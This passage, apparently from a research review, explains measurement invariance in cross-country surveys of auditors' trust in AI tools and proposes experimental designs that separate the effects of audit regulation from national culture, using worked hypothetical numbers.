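Even if researchers matched the samples and asked everyone about the same AI tool, auditors in two countries could still use the questionnaire differently. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) concludes that researchers don't understand cultural differences in trust well, and recommends using uniform measurement tools and repeating studies across cultures. But a uniform questionnaire is useful for comparing countries only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in each country.

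Researchers usually describe the relationship between trust and the answer to an item like this, leaving out random error:

score = intercept + loading × trust

The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when trust is zero on the researcher's scale.

Suppose auditors in two countries rate the statement "I can depend on this tool" from 1 to 7. Average trust is 2 in both countries and the loading is 0.8 in both, but the intercept is 3.0 in country A and 3.6 in country B. The average scores are:

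Country A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6

Country B: 3.6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2

Auditors in country B can appear to trust an AI tool more than auditors in country A even when trust is equal. They may be more likely to agree with survey statements in general. Or auditors in country A may hesitate to say they depend on the tool because inspectors there criticise unchecked reliance, even if they depend on it just as much.

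Researchers test for invariance at three levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in each country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: which items belong together | The general pattern of the answers |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly trust is related to other things |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average trust |

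Configural invariance fails if, for example, trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale in one country but separate attitudes in another. Translation can cause such failures. The German word *Vertrauen* can mean both "trust" and "confidence", so separate English items about trust and confidence may become almost the same question in German.

Without metric invariance, the same change in trust changes scores by different amounts in different countries. Suppose training raises trust from 2 to 4 in two countries, but the loading is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. The score rises by 1.6 points in the first country and 0.8 in the second, so the training looks half as effective in the second even though it raised trust equally in both.

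Comparing average trust requires scalar invariance. Alonso-Morales and colleagues compare what predicts willingness among national and regional auditors, which requires only metric invariance because a constant difference in the intercepts doesn't change how strongly two variables are related.

To test for invariance, researchers fit a model to all the countries at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between countries, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts too. If the model fits much worse with equal loadings, metric invariance has failed. If it fits well with equal loadings but much worse once the intercepts are also equal, scalar invariance has failed. When only one or two items cause the problem, researchers can let the loadings or intercepts of those items differ and compare the countries using the rest.

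A questionnaire can pass these tests and still give a false comparison. If every item has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept 0.6 points higher in country B, the data look the same as if trust were 0.75 units higher there (0.6 ÷ 0.8). The tests can detect items that differ from the others, but not an answering habit that raises all of them in this way.

To check whether respondents in different countries use a trust scale differently, researchers can describe a fictional auditor who accepts a tool's estimate after checking half of its inputs, and ask respondents how much that auditor trusts the tool. If respondents in the country with higher self-reported trust also rate the fictional auditor's trust higher, they probably give higher ratings for the same level of trust. Researchers can also observe what auditors do with the tool's outputs, such as whether they follow a wrong estimate, because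 this doesn't depend on how they interpret a 5 out of 7.

### How to separate regulation from culture

A better comparison would use one global audit firm, one AI tool and identical cases in several countries. Researchers would choose auditors of similar rank and experience, and base the cases on international accounting rules they all know. Each auditor would make a first judgement, see the tool's output and then make a final judgement.

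Suppose auditors in two countries review AI outputs, some right and some wrong, with enough evidence in the file to detect the mistakes. Auditors in the first country follow 80% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, while those in the second follow 60% and 30%. The first group relies on the tool more, but both groups follow right outputs 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

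In each country, randomly chosen auditors would receive the same outputs from a human specialist instead of an AI system, as in the loan-loss experiment by Commerford and colleagues. Researchers could then distinguish algorithm aversion from a general reluctance to take advice.

This design would still mix the effects of regulation and culture, because each country has its own version of both. Researchers therefore need cases where the rules vary within a country, such as audits of clients listed abroad. A German company with shares listed in New York generally needs an audit that meets the PCAOB's standards, even if auditors in Germany carry it out.

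Researchers could randomly split the auditors in each country into two groups, telling one that the client is listed in the United States and the other that it is listed only at home. The client's size, accounts and AI outputs would be the same for both groups. The hypothetical results below show the share of wrong AI outputs that auditors accept.

| Auditors' country | Client listed at home | Client listed in the United States |
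|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 30% |
| Country B | 55% | 45% |

In both countries, the American listing reduces acceptance of wrong outputs by 10 points. The researchers assigned the listing at random within each country, so national culture can't explain this effect. The gap between the countries stays at 15 points even when the client is subject to the same American rules, so differences in domestic audit rules probably don't explain it. If country B's figure had fallen from 55% to 30%, closing the gap, that would have suggested that domestic rules caused it.

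For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, the experiment would need about 350 independent decisions on wrong outputs in each of the two groups. If each auditor judges four wrong outputs, and the correlation between one auditor's decisions is 0.2, each group needs about 140 auditors. With two kinds of client in each of two countries, the experiment would need roughly 560 auditors, about as many as in the European public-sector survey, not counting those who receive advice from a human specialist.

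Researchers could also measure the effect of a rule change. They could run the experiment before and after one country introduces a new requirement, such as recording a reason for accepting each AI estimate, and at the same times in a country without the change. Suppose acceptance of wrong outputs falls from 40% to 28% in the first country and from 42% to 39% in the second. The rule's estimated effect is a fall of nine points, which is the 12-point fall minus the three points that would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that acceptance would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. An AI scandal or an update to the tool in only one country would break that assumption.

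Comparing firms within one country is easier but less informative. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Audit Quality* surveyed auditors at 22 local and 41 international firms in the United Arab Emirates. The international firms may have different tools, clients and training, any of which could affect auditors' opinions of AI. Wu compared branches of a single firm, which removes some of these differences. But the branches work under the same national standards, so any differences in how supportive auditors find the regulation must come from local policy or personal perception.

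### What would remain confounded

A foreign listing exposes the auditor to different standards, different inspectors and a greater risk of being sued in the United States, so the experiment would show the combined effect of all three. Researchers could separate them by telling some auditors that an inspection is likely and others that investors have threatened to sue. Auditors who have never worked on an American listing would also be reacting to what they imagine the rules are.

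Habits formed under past regulation are harder to account for. An auditor who has spent ten years under strict domestic inspections may check every AI output even when those inspectors have no authority over the client. The gap between countries that remains under American rules could therefore come from past regulation as well as culture. Studying auditors who recently moved between countries could help separate these effects, but people who move abroad may be unusual in other ways.

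Regulators in two countries can also apply the same standards differently. Participants in the IAASB's (2026) roundtables, 243 in total, called for regulators to interpret its quality management standards more consistently when firms use new technology. Researchers would need to record what inspectors in each country ask for, as well as which standards apply.

Even if a study uses one global firm, its offices may differ. Auditing may attract more cautious graduates in one country than in another, and some offices may have used the tool for longer. If everyone works in English, some auditors will find the cases harder and may therefore rely on the tool more. If researchers translate the cases, the tool's text may be more fluent in some languages than in others.

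When a study compares only two countries, any gap that remains could come from any of these differences. Adding more countries would help, particularly if some had similar rules but different cultures. For example, Denmark, Germany and Poland all apply EU audit law but have very different scores for uncertainty avoidance. But their liability laws also differ, which could explain a gap between them just as well.

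Culture affects how strictly a country regulates AI, and years of strict rules may in turn make auditors less comfortable with uncertainty. An experiment that changes the rules for one client can measure how auditors respond to those rules, but it can't show how a country's actual rules came about.
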